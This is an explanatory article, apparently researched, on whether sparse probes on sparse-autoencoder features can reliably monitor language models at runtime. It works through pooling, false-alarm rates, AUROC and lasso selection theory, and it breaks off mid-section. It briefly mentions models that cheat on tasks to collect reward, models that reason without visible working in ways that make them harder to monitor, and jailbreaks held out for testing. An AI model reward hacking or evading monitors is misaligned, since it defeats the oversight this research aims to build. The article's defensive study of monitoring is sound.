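# Can probes built on a handful of sparse features serve as reliable runtime safety monitors?

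## What is a sparse probe, and what must a runtime safety monitor do?

A runtime safety monitor is a program that checks a language model while people use it and raises an alarm when a request or the model's own behaviour looks harmful. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the purpose as detecting concerning behaviour and triggering an automatic safeguard or human review. A monitor can work from text: the user's request, the model's answers and actions, or the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It can also work from the numbers the model computes internally, as a sparse probe does. A sparse probe is a small classifier that combines a handful of these numbers, ideally ones a person can name, into a single score.

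Runtime monitors still usually read text. According to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), operators now commonly use a second language model to review the first one's actions, written reasoning or both. Interest in the internal numbers has grown because frontier models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the problems earlier models could solve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent. Probes on internal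 numbers are already being tried as a supplement to monitoring text. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), built probes to catch, in real time, models that cheat on a task to collect its reward.

### From a prompt to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model used in many experiments on this subject, has 42 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers.

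A probe is a small classifier that people train on such numbers. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the input vector, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Probes are attractive as runtime monitors because they add almost no computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway to answer (Tillman and Mossing, 2025, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*).

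The trouble is that the single coordinates of an activation seldom mean anything to a person. A model represents far more concepts than it has coordinates, so it stores each concept as a direction that runs across many of them, and each coordinate takes part in many concepts. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo it. It is a separate network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write its two halves as

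$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the first line, turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers into $M$ feature strengths, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The decoder, on the second, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds everything up again to get $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, a copy of the original. The directions are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the full set of them is the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ keeps the strengths sparse: in the Gemma Scope SAEs it leaves a value alone if it exceeds a threshold that training has set for that feature, and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training minimises

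$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

which is the squared error of the copy plus a charge $\lambda$ for every feature that is not zero. A higher charge gives fewer active features and a worse copy.

Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with between 16,384 and about a million features. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for the newer Gemma 3 models, aiming for between 10 and 150 active features on a typical token. The training objective has no term for harm, so researchers must check after training whether any feature corresponds to harmful intent and whether anyone can tell what a given feature represents.

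In an invented example, a user asks Gemma 2 9B, "How do I open my neighbour's lock without a key?" The tokenizer splits the question into 12 tokens, and one layer of the model produces an activation of 3,584 numbers for each token. The encoder of a small SAE turns these activations into a table with 12 rows, one per token, and 16,384 columns, one per feature. Nearly all the entries are zero. Suppose people have labelled one of these features "break-ins", and its strength is 6 on "lock", 4 on "key", 2 on the question mark and 0 on every other token.

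To judge the whole prompt, the monitor needs one number per feature instead of the 12 in the table. Reducing them to one is called pooling. Last-token pooling keeps the value in the final row (2), mean pooling averages over the tokens (1), and max pooling keeps the largest value (6). If the monitor uses max pooling and also reads a feature labelled "asking for instructions", whose maximum is 4, then with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −4, the score is 0.8 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = 2.8. The logistic function turns this into 0.94. If the operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.9, the alarm goes off, and it would probably also go off for someone locked out of their own house.

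The best way to pool features across tokens depends on the task. Tillman and Mossing found max pooling crucial for SAE features when they looked for harassment and violence in ChatGPT-4o's activations, but it made probes on the raw activations worse. They expected this, because taking the maximum of each coordinate separately makes sense only where each coordinate means something by itself. For film reviews, reading only the last token worked better than max pooling, apparently because the model aggregates a review's sentiment at its end. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for harmful intent in users' prompts and found max pooling only slightly better than reading the single marker that closes the user's turn. Averaging across tokens makes it harder to tell what kind of token activated a feature.

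The maximum is convenient for a monitor that runs during a conversation, because the monitor only has to store the largest value so far for each feature. But that value never falls, so a long harmless conversation has more chances to trigger a false alarm than a short one, and an error rate measured on short prompts may not hold for long conversations.

### Dense probes, SAE probes and sparse probes

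A dense probe reads every coordinate of the raw activation, so on Gemma 2 9B it has 3,584 weights. An SAE probe reads any number of SAE features. A sparse probe is an SAE probe that reads only a few, here from 1 to about 50.

Papers often use one name for SAE probes of all sizes, which makes results seem to support more than they do. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes over plain ones for operators who have the resources to train an SAE but little computing power to spare at runtime. Their best probe used about 1,000 of the roughly 512,000 features in their SAE's dictionary. That is a very small share, but still too many for a person to understand their weighted sum as the reason for an alarm. In one case, harassment with the largest training set, 10 features gave competitive results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built 16-feature probes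 for interpretability and separate 128-feature probes for performance. Smith and colleagues tested single features and sets of 2 to 50, so their work is some of the most direct evidence on probes small enough for a person to read.

### The case for a handful

Sparse probing predates its use with SAEs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most *k* neurons, the model's own internal units, and lowered *k* from 256 to 1 to see how few were enough. They looked for more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or the tense of a verb, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some properties seemed to have a dedicated neuron. One neuron responded to French, and when the researchers fixed it at zero in the smallest model, prediction error rose by 8% on French text but barely rose on other text. Other properties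 required several neurons. For example, three neurons each responded to many unrelated phrases, but their summed activations identified "social security" almost perfectly.

They wanted to locate concepts inside a model, not to guard one, but their reasons for using few inputs are now also used to argue for sparse monitors. One is that a person can read a short list. In the lock example, 4.8 points of the score come from "break-ins" and 2 from "asking for instructions", so a reviewer can see at once that ownership of the lock plays no part. A short list is also easier to audit before anyone switches the monitor on. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for politicians trained on politicians' names and random words, which may only have learned to detect people. That mistake is hard to see in thousands of weights on unnamed coordinates, but easy to see when the probe uses a feature that activates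 on every personal name.

The remaining reason is that a classifier with few weights is less able to memorise its training set. Smith and colleagues trained on 4,046 prompts, and a linear classifier with 3,584 free weights can almost always fit that many points perfectly even if the labels are random, while a probe with 16 weights cannot. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because choosing the 16 features is also a way of fitting the data, and a dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 10^54 different sets of 16.

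Smith and colleagues initially expected sparse probes to hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, but later grew less sure that the argument for this was sound. They distinguish three kinds of pattern a probe can learn from its training set: noise, which is peculiar to the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold throughout the source of the data but fail elsewhere; and true signal. Using few weights protects against noise, but so does more data. It may give no protection against spurious correlations, since an SAE can have as clean a feature for a spurious correlation as for the true signal. Harmful intent also need not be a simple combination of a few concepts. These doubts seem logically sound to me, so experiments are needed to determine whether sparse probes overfit less.

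### Four tests of reliability

A monitor's reliability depends on how it performs in use, and four tests cover most of what an operator would want to know.

A runtime safety monitor must, among other things, detect harmful cases at a low false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags at its chosen threshold, and recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches at the same threshold. The two should be reported together, because lowering the threshold can raise recall at the expense of more false positives.

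Another question is whether retraining selects the same features. Engineers retrain a monitor when they collect new labels or update the model, and they may also have to train a new SAE from a new random starting point. If the new probe relies on different features, the audit of the old ones no longer applies. Detection may not get worse, so the change is easy to overlook. The features can change by chance because, as Gurnee and colleagues warn, a search for the smallest sufficient set will leave out some neurons when several carry the same information in the dataset.

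Performance under distribution shift is a separate matter, and perhaps the most important one for safety. The people a monitor is meant to stop choose their own wording, language and ways of disguising a request, and they have an incentive to choose ones missing from the training data. Smith and colleagues therefore reserved certain jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, for testing only.

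The last test is whether the explanations accurately describe what the monitor does. A feature's label is a person's summary of the text that activates it, usually the text that activates it most. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to one compound word but, on a wider sample of text, also responded to many unrelated phrases. Anyone who looked only at the top 20 examples would have missed this. A monitor built on such a neuron can raise alarms for reasons its label doesn't cover. Dense probes are exempt from this test only because they have no labeled parts to check.

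### Rare harms and false alarms

How low must the false positive rate be? The answer depends on how rare the harm is. Take a service where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor with 90% recall. Among a million requests there are 100 harmful ones, and the monitor catches 90. There are also 999,900 harmless ones. A false positive rate of 1% sounds strict, yet it flags 9,999 of them, so only 90 alarms in 10,089 are correct, or about 0.9%. At a rate of 0.1% there are about 1,000 false alarms, and about 8% of all alarms are correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct (the precision) is

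$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per roughly 11,000 harmless requests.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer would read about 12 flagged requests for each harmful one, which a company might accept. At the 1% rate, the reviewer would read 112. Even that may be tolerable if the alarm only sends the request to a slower, better check, but neither rate is tolerable if the alarm cuts the user off.

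Gurnee and colleagues found the same problem with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. On their test data, it had an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). But in ordinary text, titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which outnumbered the titles but were still so rare that a random sample of other text would include very few.

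Research papers mostly report a different figure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kantamneni and colleagues chose it because it does not depend on a threshold, which is sensible for comparing methods over 113 datasets. But an operator has to pick a threshold, and the AUROC doesn't measure how well a monitor works at that threshold. For example, a monitor could score every harmful request above 99% of harmless ones but below the remaining 1%. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch a harmful request would also flag that 1%, so at the base rate above, at most about 1% of its alarms would be correct. A second monitor could score 98% of harmful requests above every harmless one and score the other 2% no differently from random harmless requests. Its AUROC would also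 be 0.99, but it could catch 98 of the 100 harmful requests with no false alarms.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, over all rates from 0 to 1. A monitor for rare harms has to operate at false positive rates below 0.1%. That range is a thousandth of the curve's width, so it can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. A monitor can therefore have an AUROC of 0.999 even if at most 9% of its alarms are correct.

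The remedy is to measure the false-alarm rate directly, but this takes a lot of harmless data. Tillman and Mossing's harassment test set had 373 harmless passages, which was enough for their comparison of methods. One false alarm in that set is a rate of 0.27%, and even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.8% at 95% confidence. Showing that a monitor's rate is below 0.01% at the same confidence would take about 30,000 harmless cases, drawn from the traffic the monitor will run on, with no false alarms.

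## When does the lasso select the right features?

A sparse probe reads a few features that some procedure selects from the SAE's dictionary, and an audit of those features' labels is only as reliable as that selection.

The best-understood procedure is the lasso, a regression with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Its theory assumes that the label depends on a fixed set of $k$ relevant features, called the support, and that the other $p-k$ features add no information about the label once those $k$ are known. Selecting the right features means recovering exactly that set from $n$ labelled examples. SAE features may not satisfy these assumptions, and recovery can fail even when they do.

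### Ways to choose a handful

The cheapest method is to rank features by their difference in class means. For each feature, take its average strength on the harmful examples, subtract its average on the harmless ones, and ignore the sign:

$$d_j = \left|\,\bar z_j^{\text{harmful}} - \bar z_j^{\text{harmless}}\right|$$

For their 16- and 128-feature probes, Kantamneni and colleagues ranked every feature in the dictionary on up to 1,024 training examples, kept the top-ranked ones, and then trained a logistic regression on them with the lasso's L1 penalty. The regression cannot recover a feature that the ranking dropped, so any guarantee for the penalised regression covers only the features that were kept.

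L1-penalised logistic regression can also run on the whole dictionary. If $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one, and $s_i$ is the probe's score, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|w_j|$$

The lasso in the strict sense has the same penalty but a squared error:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_i\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|w_j|$$

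Most of the theory is about this second version, because its equations are simpler. The elastic net adds the term $\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ to either version. If two features are identical, the lasso's penalty is the same however the weight is split between them, but the elastic net's is lowest when the split is even. The elastic net therefore tends to keep groups of related features, which makes its list of selected features longer.

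All these penalties pull weights towards zero, so researchers often refit the probe on only the chosen features, without a penalty. Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, showed that even when the lasso selects the right features, its weights are less accurate than those from ordinary least squares on the same features. Refitting corrects the weights but cannot add a missing feature. If a relevant feature was not chosen, related features that were chosen absorb part of its weight. Bühlmann and Mandozzi (2012), in *High-dimensional variable screening and bias in subsequent inference, with an empirical comparison*, derived limits on the resulting bias.

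Feature scale affects nearly all of this. Suppose feature A has strength 50 on 10% of harmful and 4% of harmless examples, while feature B has strength 2 on 90% of harmful and 5% of harmless ones. B is the better detector, but ranking by difference in means puts A first, at 3.0 to B's 1.7. If there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, dividing each feature by its standard deviation changes these differences to about 0.24 for A and 1.7 for B, which reverses the order.

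The lasso also favours features with large values, because they need only small weights and so incur a smaller penalty. Multiplying a feature by 10 cuts its L1 penalty to a tenth and its squared penalty to a hundredth for the same effect on the score. Only the unpenalised refit gives the same predictions at any scale. Statisticians usually standardise features first. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2009) assumes that all features are on the same scale, and *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) centres and scales every column. But standardising greatly magnifies SAE features that are rarely active. A feature that is active with strength 1 on one example in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so standardising turns that 1 into about 32, and a few chance activations can then move the probe's score a long way.

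### Why weights become exactly zero

For a single standardised feature, the lasso moves the least-squares weight $c$ towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping if it reaches zero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and a weight of 0.15 becomes 0. A squared penalty of the same size divides both weights by 1.2 instead, giving 0.25 and 0.125. It never shrinks a nonzero weight to exactly zero, because its slope vanishes as the weight approaches zero. The lasso can, because it penalises the absolute value of the weight, whose slope stays the same all the way down.

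With many features, a similar rule applies to each one. Let $r_i = y_i - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_i$ be the residual, the part of label $i$ that the current weights leave unexplained. A set of weights solves the lasso if and only if, for every feature $j$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,r_i = \lambda\,\text{sign}(w_j)\quad\text{if } w_j \neq 0$$

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,r_i\right| \le \lambda\quad\text{if } w_j = 0$$

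The sum measures how closely a feature tracks what is still unexplained. The lasso leaves a feature out as long as its sum is at most $\lambda$, and sets the weight of each included feature so that that feature's sum is exactly $\lambda$.

For logistic regression the rule is the same, except that the residual is the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability. Before any feature has entered, the predicted probability is the share $\pi$ of harmful examples, and the sum for feature $j$ has size $\pi(1-\pi)\,d_j$. So as $\lambda$ decreases from a high value, the first feature to enter is the one with the largest difference in means, which is also the first feature in the ranking by class means. The methods differ only from the second feature on, because the lasso recomputes the residual and the ranking does not. If a dictionary has 16 near-copies of one good feature, the ranking may fill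 a 16-feature probe with them. In the lasso, a second copy adds little to the fit once the first has explained its part of the label.

Ranking can also miss a relevant feature. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.5 and true weights of 1 and −0.5. The second feature's covariance with the label is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 0, so it looks useless on its own, however much data is used. Nouraie and colleagues note more generally that ranking features one at a time is safe only if every relevant feature clearly correlates with the label on its own, and that correlations among features often break this condition.

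Statisticians call the one-at-a-time approach marginal regression. *A Comparison of the Lasso and Marginal Regression* (Genovese, Jin and colleagues, 2012) examined it as an alternative to the lasso that needs less computation. The success of marginal regression also depends on how unequal the true weights are, which *On the support recovery of marginal regression* (2019) includes in its analysis. A strong feature adds variation to the label, which acts as noise when ranking a weak feature. With ten independent relevant features and little other noise, making one ten times as strong as the rest means the ranking needs roughly eleven times as much data to find the weak ones.

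### The irrepresentable condition

The lasso can also fail no matter how much data it has, and the optimality rule explains why. Suppose there is no noise and the lasso has selected exactly the relevant features. The penalty still shrinks their weights towards zero, so part of the label remains unexplained. An irrelevant feature that resembles the relevant ones will correlate with this remainder, and if the correlation is strong enough, the lasso will select that feature too.

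To make this exact, let $C_{11}$ be the matrix of correlations among the relevant features, and $C_{21}$ the matrix of correlations between irrelevant and relevant ones. The penalty shifts the relevant weights by $-\lambda C_{11}^{-1}\text{sign}(\mathbf{w}_1)$, where $\mathbf{w}_1$ holds their true values. The irrelevant features' sums with the residual are then $\lambda\, C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}\text{sign}(\mathbf{w}_1)$, and each has to stay below $\lambda$ in size. The $\lambda$ cancels, which leaves

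$$\left|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\text{sign}(\mathbf{w}_1)\right| < 1$$

for every irrelevant feature. This is the irrepresentable condition. To check it for one irrelevant feature, regress that feature on the relevant ones, give each coefficient a plus or minus according to the sign of the relevant feature's true weight, and add them up. The total must lie between −1 and 1. Neither $\lambda$ nor $n$ appears, so tuning the penalty or collecting more examples cannot repair a violation.

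Zhao and Yu (2006) proved in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* that the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for correct selection. With a fixed number of features, if the total stays below 1 by some margin, the chance that the lasso finds the right features with the right signs approaches 1 exponentially fast as the data grow. If the condition fails, this chance does not approach 1, even with the best $\lambda$ chosen in hindsight for each dataset. Wainwright showed that when the total exceeds 1 and the noise is symmetric, the chance of recovering the right signs is at most one half at any sample size.

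The lock example can illustrate this failure. Suppose the two relevant features, "break-ins" and "asking for instructions", are uncorrelated and each have a true weight of 1. A third feature, "household tools", is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. All three are standardised. The condition's total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, above the limit of 1. With unlimited data, the lasso gives the following weights.

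| Penalty $\lambda$ | Break-ins | Asking for instructions | Household tools (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The irrelevant feature enters first, because its covariance with the label is 1.2 and that of each relevant feature is only 1. It is the only feature in the probe until $\lambda$ falls to 0.7, and it keeps some weight at every $\lambda > 0$. The probe could use just the two relevant features only at $\lambda = 0$, but with a finite dataset, noise gives every feature some weight there, so no value of $\lambda$ selects the right pair.

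The signs of the true weights also matter. If "asking for instructions" had a weight of −1, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso could select the right features. Zhao and Yu tested same-sign and opposite-sign weights on 1,000 examples. Their irrelevant feature was two thirds of each relevant one plus noise, so the total was 4/3 when both true weights were positive. With weights of 2 and 3, the lasso picked the irrelevant feature first and never dropped it, but with −2 and 3, a suitable penalty excluded it.

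The elastic net does no better here. Under its optimality rule, "household tools" is excluded only if the L1 penalty is above 1.2, while the relevant features are included only if it is below 1. Ranking features by covariance with the label also puts the irrelevant "household tools" first, so a two-feature probe would consist of it and one of the relevant features.

Selecting features with a small penalty and then pruning them works. When $\lambda$ is below 0.7, the lasso keeps all three features. Refitting without the penalty on enough data then gives the irrelevant feature a weight close to zero, so a search over subsets of the three can drop it. Zhao and Yu report that a similar procedure, a lasso followed by best-subset selection, consistently found the right model in their simulations. They also attribute the lasso's failure to excessive shrinkage of the relevant weights, for which the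 irrelevant feature compensates.

Penalising the irrelevant feature more heavily would also help. A penalty 1.3 times as large for "household tools" raises its limit from 1 to 1.3, so the total of 1.2 is now below the limit. The adaptive lasso uses this idea, setting a separate penalty for each feature based on a first estimate of its weight. Nouraie and colleagues point out that good first estimates are hard to get when there are many more features than examples, and that taking them from an ordinary lasso can reinforce its mistakes.

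Zhao and Yu show that the condition holds whenever every correlation between features is smaller in absolute value than $1/(2k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of relevant features. This limit is about 0.053 for 10 relevant features and about 0.010 for 50. The condition can also hold with larger correlations, because positive and negative terms partly cancel, but no larger limit would guarantee it.

Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation matrices and counted how many passed. With 8 features, one of them relevant, all the matrices passed. With 256 features, 19.5% passed when 32 features were relevant, and none passed when 64 were. These matrices had substantial correlations by design, so the percentages do not apply to an SAE dictionary, but the trend suggests that longer lists of relevant features are harder to recover. In a separate simulation with 32 features, 5 of them relevant, the lasso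 almost always found the right model when the total was below 0.8 and rarely did when it was above 1.3.

### How strong a signal, and how many examples?

Even when correlations between features are harmless, the lasso can miss a relevant feature whose weight is too small. In a finite sample, irrelevant features correlate with the noise by chance. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest such correlation among $p$ standardised features is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln p/n}$, and $\lambda$ must exceed this to exclude every irrelevant feature. But a penalty of $\lambda$ also removes any independent relevant feature whose weight is below about $\lambda$. With $p = 131{,}072$ and $\sigma = 1$, the smallest weight the lasso can keep is about 0.15 for 1,024 examples and 0.08 for 4,046. Rare kinds of harm may well have their own features with small average weights, and the lasso would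 drop these first.

The number of examples matters in a second way, and Wainwright's proof makes it visible. The proof is called a primal-dual witness and has four steps:

1. Pretend to know the support, and solve the lasso with the relevant features only.
2. Record the signs of the resulting weights.
3. For each irrelevant feature, compute its sum with the residual, divide by $\lambda$, and check that the result lies strictly between −1 and 1.
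4. Check that the relevant weights have the correct signs.

If all the checks succeed, the small solution also satisfies the optimality rule for the full problem, so it is the full lasso's only solution and the selection is correct. If step 3 or step 4 fails, the lasso does not recover the right signs. Nobody can run this procedure on real data, because it requires knowing the correct features in advance. It is useful because it reduces a question about searching through 131,072 features to one about how large $p-k$ random numbers get.

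For independent features with a normal distribution, these numbers are easy to describe. In the 2006 version of the work, Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, showed that, given the relevant features and the noise, each number in step 3 is normal with mean zero. Its variance is close to $k/(n-k-1)$ if $\lambda$ is large enough compared with the noise. The largest of $p-k$ such numbers is about $\sqrt{2\ln(p-k)}$ standard deviations from zero. Keeping it below 1 requires

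$$n > 2k\ln(p-k) + k + 1$$

As problems get larger, the chance that the lasso selects the right features tends to 1 if the sample size is above this threshold and the weights are large enough, and to 0 below the threshold for any penalty. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 features, the chance rose sharply near the predicted sample size, and the rise was steeper for larger problems.

With 10 relevant features in a dictionary of 131,072 independent ones, the main term, $2k\ln(p-k)$, is 20 × 11.78, or about 236 examples, and the two small terms bring the total to 247. The size of the dictionary has little effect: 16,384 features would need about 205 examples, and a million about 288. The number of relevant features matters much more, since 50 in the original dictionary would need about 1,230. A few hundred labelled prompts take little effort to collect, so choosing ten SAE features would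 be easy if the features were independent and strong enough.

Correlated features increase the sample size required. In the 2006 result, the main term in the sample size that guarantees success scales with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the margin by which the features satisfy a strict form of the irrepresentable condition. Compared with a margin of 1, a margin of 0.5 quadruples this term and a margin of 0.1 multiplies it by 100. When the margin is close to zero, the condition still holds, but a dataset of realistic size may be too small.

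Wainwright notes that when the features are independent and the relevant ones are a vanishing share of the total, any method, even an exhaustive search over all subsets, needs as many examples as the lasso, up to a constant factor.

### The logistic version

Probes predict a yes-or-no label, so the logistic case is closer to practice. In *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010) studied a network of variables that each take the value 1 or −1. They predicted each variable from all the others with an L1-penalised logistic regression and asked whether the non-zero weights identified its true neighbours. If one variable is the label and the others are features, this is the same problem as choosing features for a sparse probe.

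The conditions have the same form as before, but with the Fisher information matrix in place of the correlation matrix. The Fisher matrix weights each example in proportion to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the example's true probability of being positive. This weight is highest at $q = 0.5$, and an example with $q = 0.99$ gets about 4% of that maximum. Whether the conditions hold therefore depends mostly on how features correlate in borderline cases. Blatantly harmful and obviously innocent prompts have little influence, even if they make up most of a training set.

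Let $Q$ be this matrix, $S$ the set of relevant features and $S^c$ the rest. The counterpart of the irrepresentable condition is

$$\left\lVert Q_{S^cS}\,(Q_{SS})^{-1}\right\rVert_\infty \le 1-\alpha$$

for some margin $\alpha$ above zero. The double bars mean that the coefficients for each irrelevant feature are added without regard to sign, so opposite signs cannot cancel as they did in the lock example. In addition, the relevant features must not be nearly redundant: the smallest eigenvalue of $Q_{SS}$ must be at least some positive $C_{\min}$. The theorem then requires

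$$\lambda \ge \frac{16(2-\alpha)}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln p}{n}}, \qquad n > L\,k^3\ln p$$

where $L$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. With high probability the regression then excludes every irrelevant feature and includes every relevant one whose weight is at least $10\sqrt{k}\,\lambda/C_{\min}$.

The sample-size threshold now has a factor of $k^3$, where the linear threshold had $k$. The factor drops to $k^2$ if the conditions hold in the sample and not only in the population. Both thresholds are sufficient conditions, so the logistic lasso may need much less data than these thresholds.

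The guarantee is too weak to be useful for a probe of realistic size. With 131,072 features, 10 of them relevant, 4,046 examples and the best possible margin, $\alpha = 1$, the prescribed penalty is at least 0.86. A penalty of 1 is enough to set every weight to zero when all variables are 1 or −1. The lasso is certain to find only features with weights of at least 27, and no plausible feature would have a weight that large. The kind of condition that selection depends on and the slow growth in $p$ do carry over to practice.

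### Accurate on the wrong features

Predicting well is much easier than selecting the right features. An error of $\mathbf{d}$ in the estimated weights adds $\mathbf{d}^{\mathsf T}C\,\mathbf{d}$ to the expected squared prediction error, where $C$ is the correlation matrix of all the standardised features. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99, and a probe puts a weight of 1 on one when it belongs on the other. The added error is only 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02. The more alike two features are, the harder they are to tell apart, but the less confusing them affects the predictions.

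Chatterjee (2013), in *Assumptionless consistency of the Lasso*, turned this into a theorem with no condition on the correlations. Let $K$ be a limit on the sum of absolute true weights, which the lasso also uses as its limit, let $M$ be the largest size of any feature value, and let the noise be normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then the expected squared prediction error, apart from the noise in the labels, is at most

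$$2KM\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2p)}{n}} + 8K^2M^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2p^2)}{n}}$$

This bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, even if some features are exact copies of others, but it is loose. With 131,072 features, 4,046 examples and $K = M = \sigma = 1$, it comes to 1.03, while always predicting zero has an error of at most 1. It takes about 430,000 examples to bring the bound down to 0.1. Chatterjee points out that such a result addresses the concern about prediction accuracy but not the concern about interpretation.

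Without conditions on the correlations between features, the known bounds on the lasso's prediction error shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?* (2015) explains. Under a restricted eigenvalue condition, they shrink faster, in proportion to $k\ln p/n$. Roughly, this condition rules out sizeable weights, concentrated on the relevant features, that nearly cancel out in the predictions. In *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso*, van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009) ranked the conditions in the literature and found that the weakest one giving the fast rate is the compatibility condition, a close relative of the restricted eigenvalue condition. The stronger irrepresentable condition implies it. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) likewise reports that correct selection requires the irrepresentable condition and a minimum size for the relevant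 weights, while prediction at the slow rate requires no condition on the features.

The lock example falls between the two. The smallest eigenvalue of its correlation matrix is about 0.15, well above zero, so the fast rate applies even though selection fails. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the wrong feature is still in the probe, but the predictions lose only about 1% of the variance that the two relevant features explain. If the probe may have only one feature, the best choice is the irrelevant one, "household tools". After refitting, it captures 72% of that variance, while either relevant feature alone captures 50%. A tight limit on the number of features can therefore favour a feature that stands in for several concepts.

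The usual way of choosing $\lambda$ makes wrong selections more likely. Engineers try several values and keep the one that predicts best on validation data, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with ten values, scored by AUROC. This suits prediction, and *Prediction error of cross-validated Lasso* (2015) bounds the prediction error of a variant of the procedure with no special assumption about the features. But the chosen $\lambda$ tends to be too low for correct selection, because a penalty high enough to keep out all irrelevant features also shrinks the relevant weights, which hurts prediction.

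Meinshausen and Bühlmann observed this in data on vitamin B2 production in a bacterium, with 115 samples and 4,088 gene measurements. They shuffled all but 6 of the genes across the samples, which destroyed any real link between those genes and the vitamin. The model that cross-validation chose still included 14 of the shuffled genes.

They could count these errors only because they had chosen the true features themselves. With a real probe, nobody knows the true features, and testing on held-out data from the same source does not reveal a wrong selection, because the features have the same correlations there as in the training data. In the lock example, a probe that relies on "household tools" does well on such a test but misses a burglar who never mentions a tool.

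## Do sparse autoencoder features meet the lasso's conditions?

The lasso's guarantees require features that are not too strongly correlated with one another, are active often enough to measure, and together capture everything the label depends on. The SAE training objective has no term for any of these conditions, and its pressure toward few active features often works against them.

### Parents, children and holes

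Concepts form hierarchies. For example, a model might represent a parent concept, "weapons", and three children, "explosives", "firearms" and "kitchen knives". For the word "grenade", the dictionary easiest for a person to read would activate both "weapons" and "explosives". But training penalises every active feature, so it favours arrangements with a lower total penalty.

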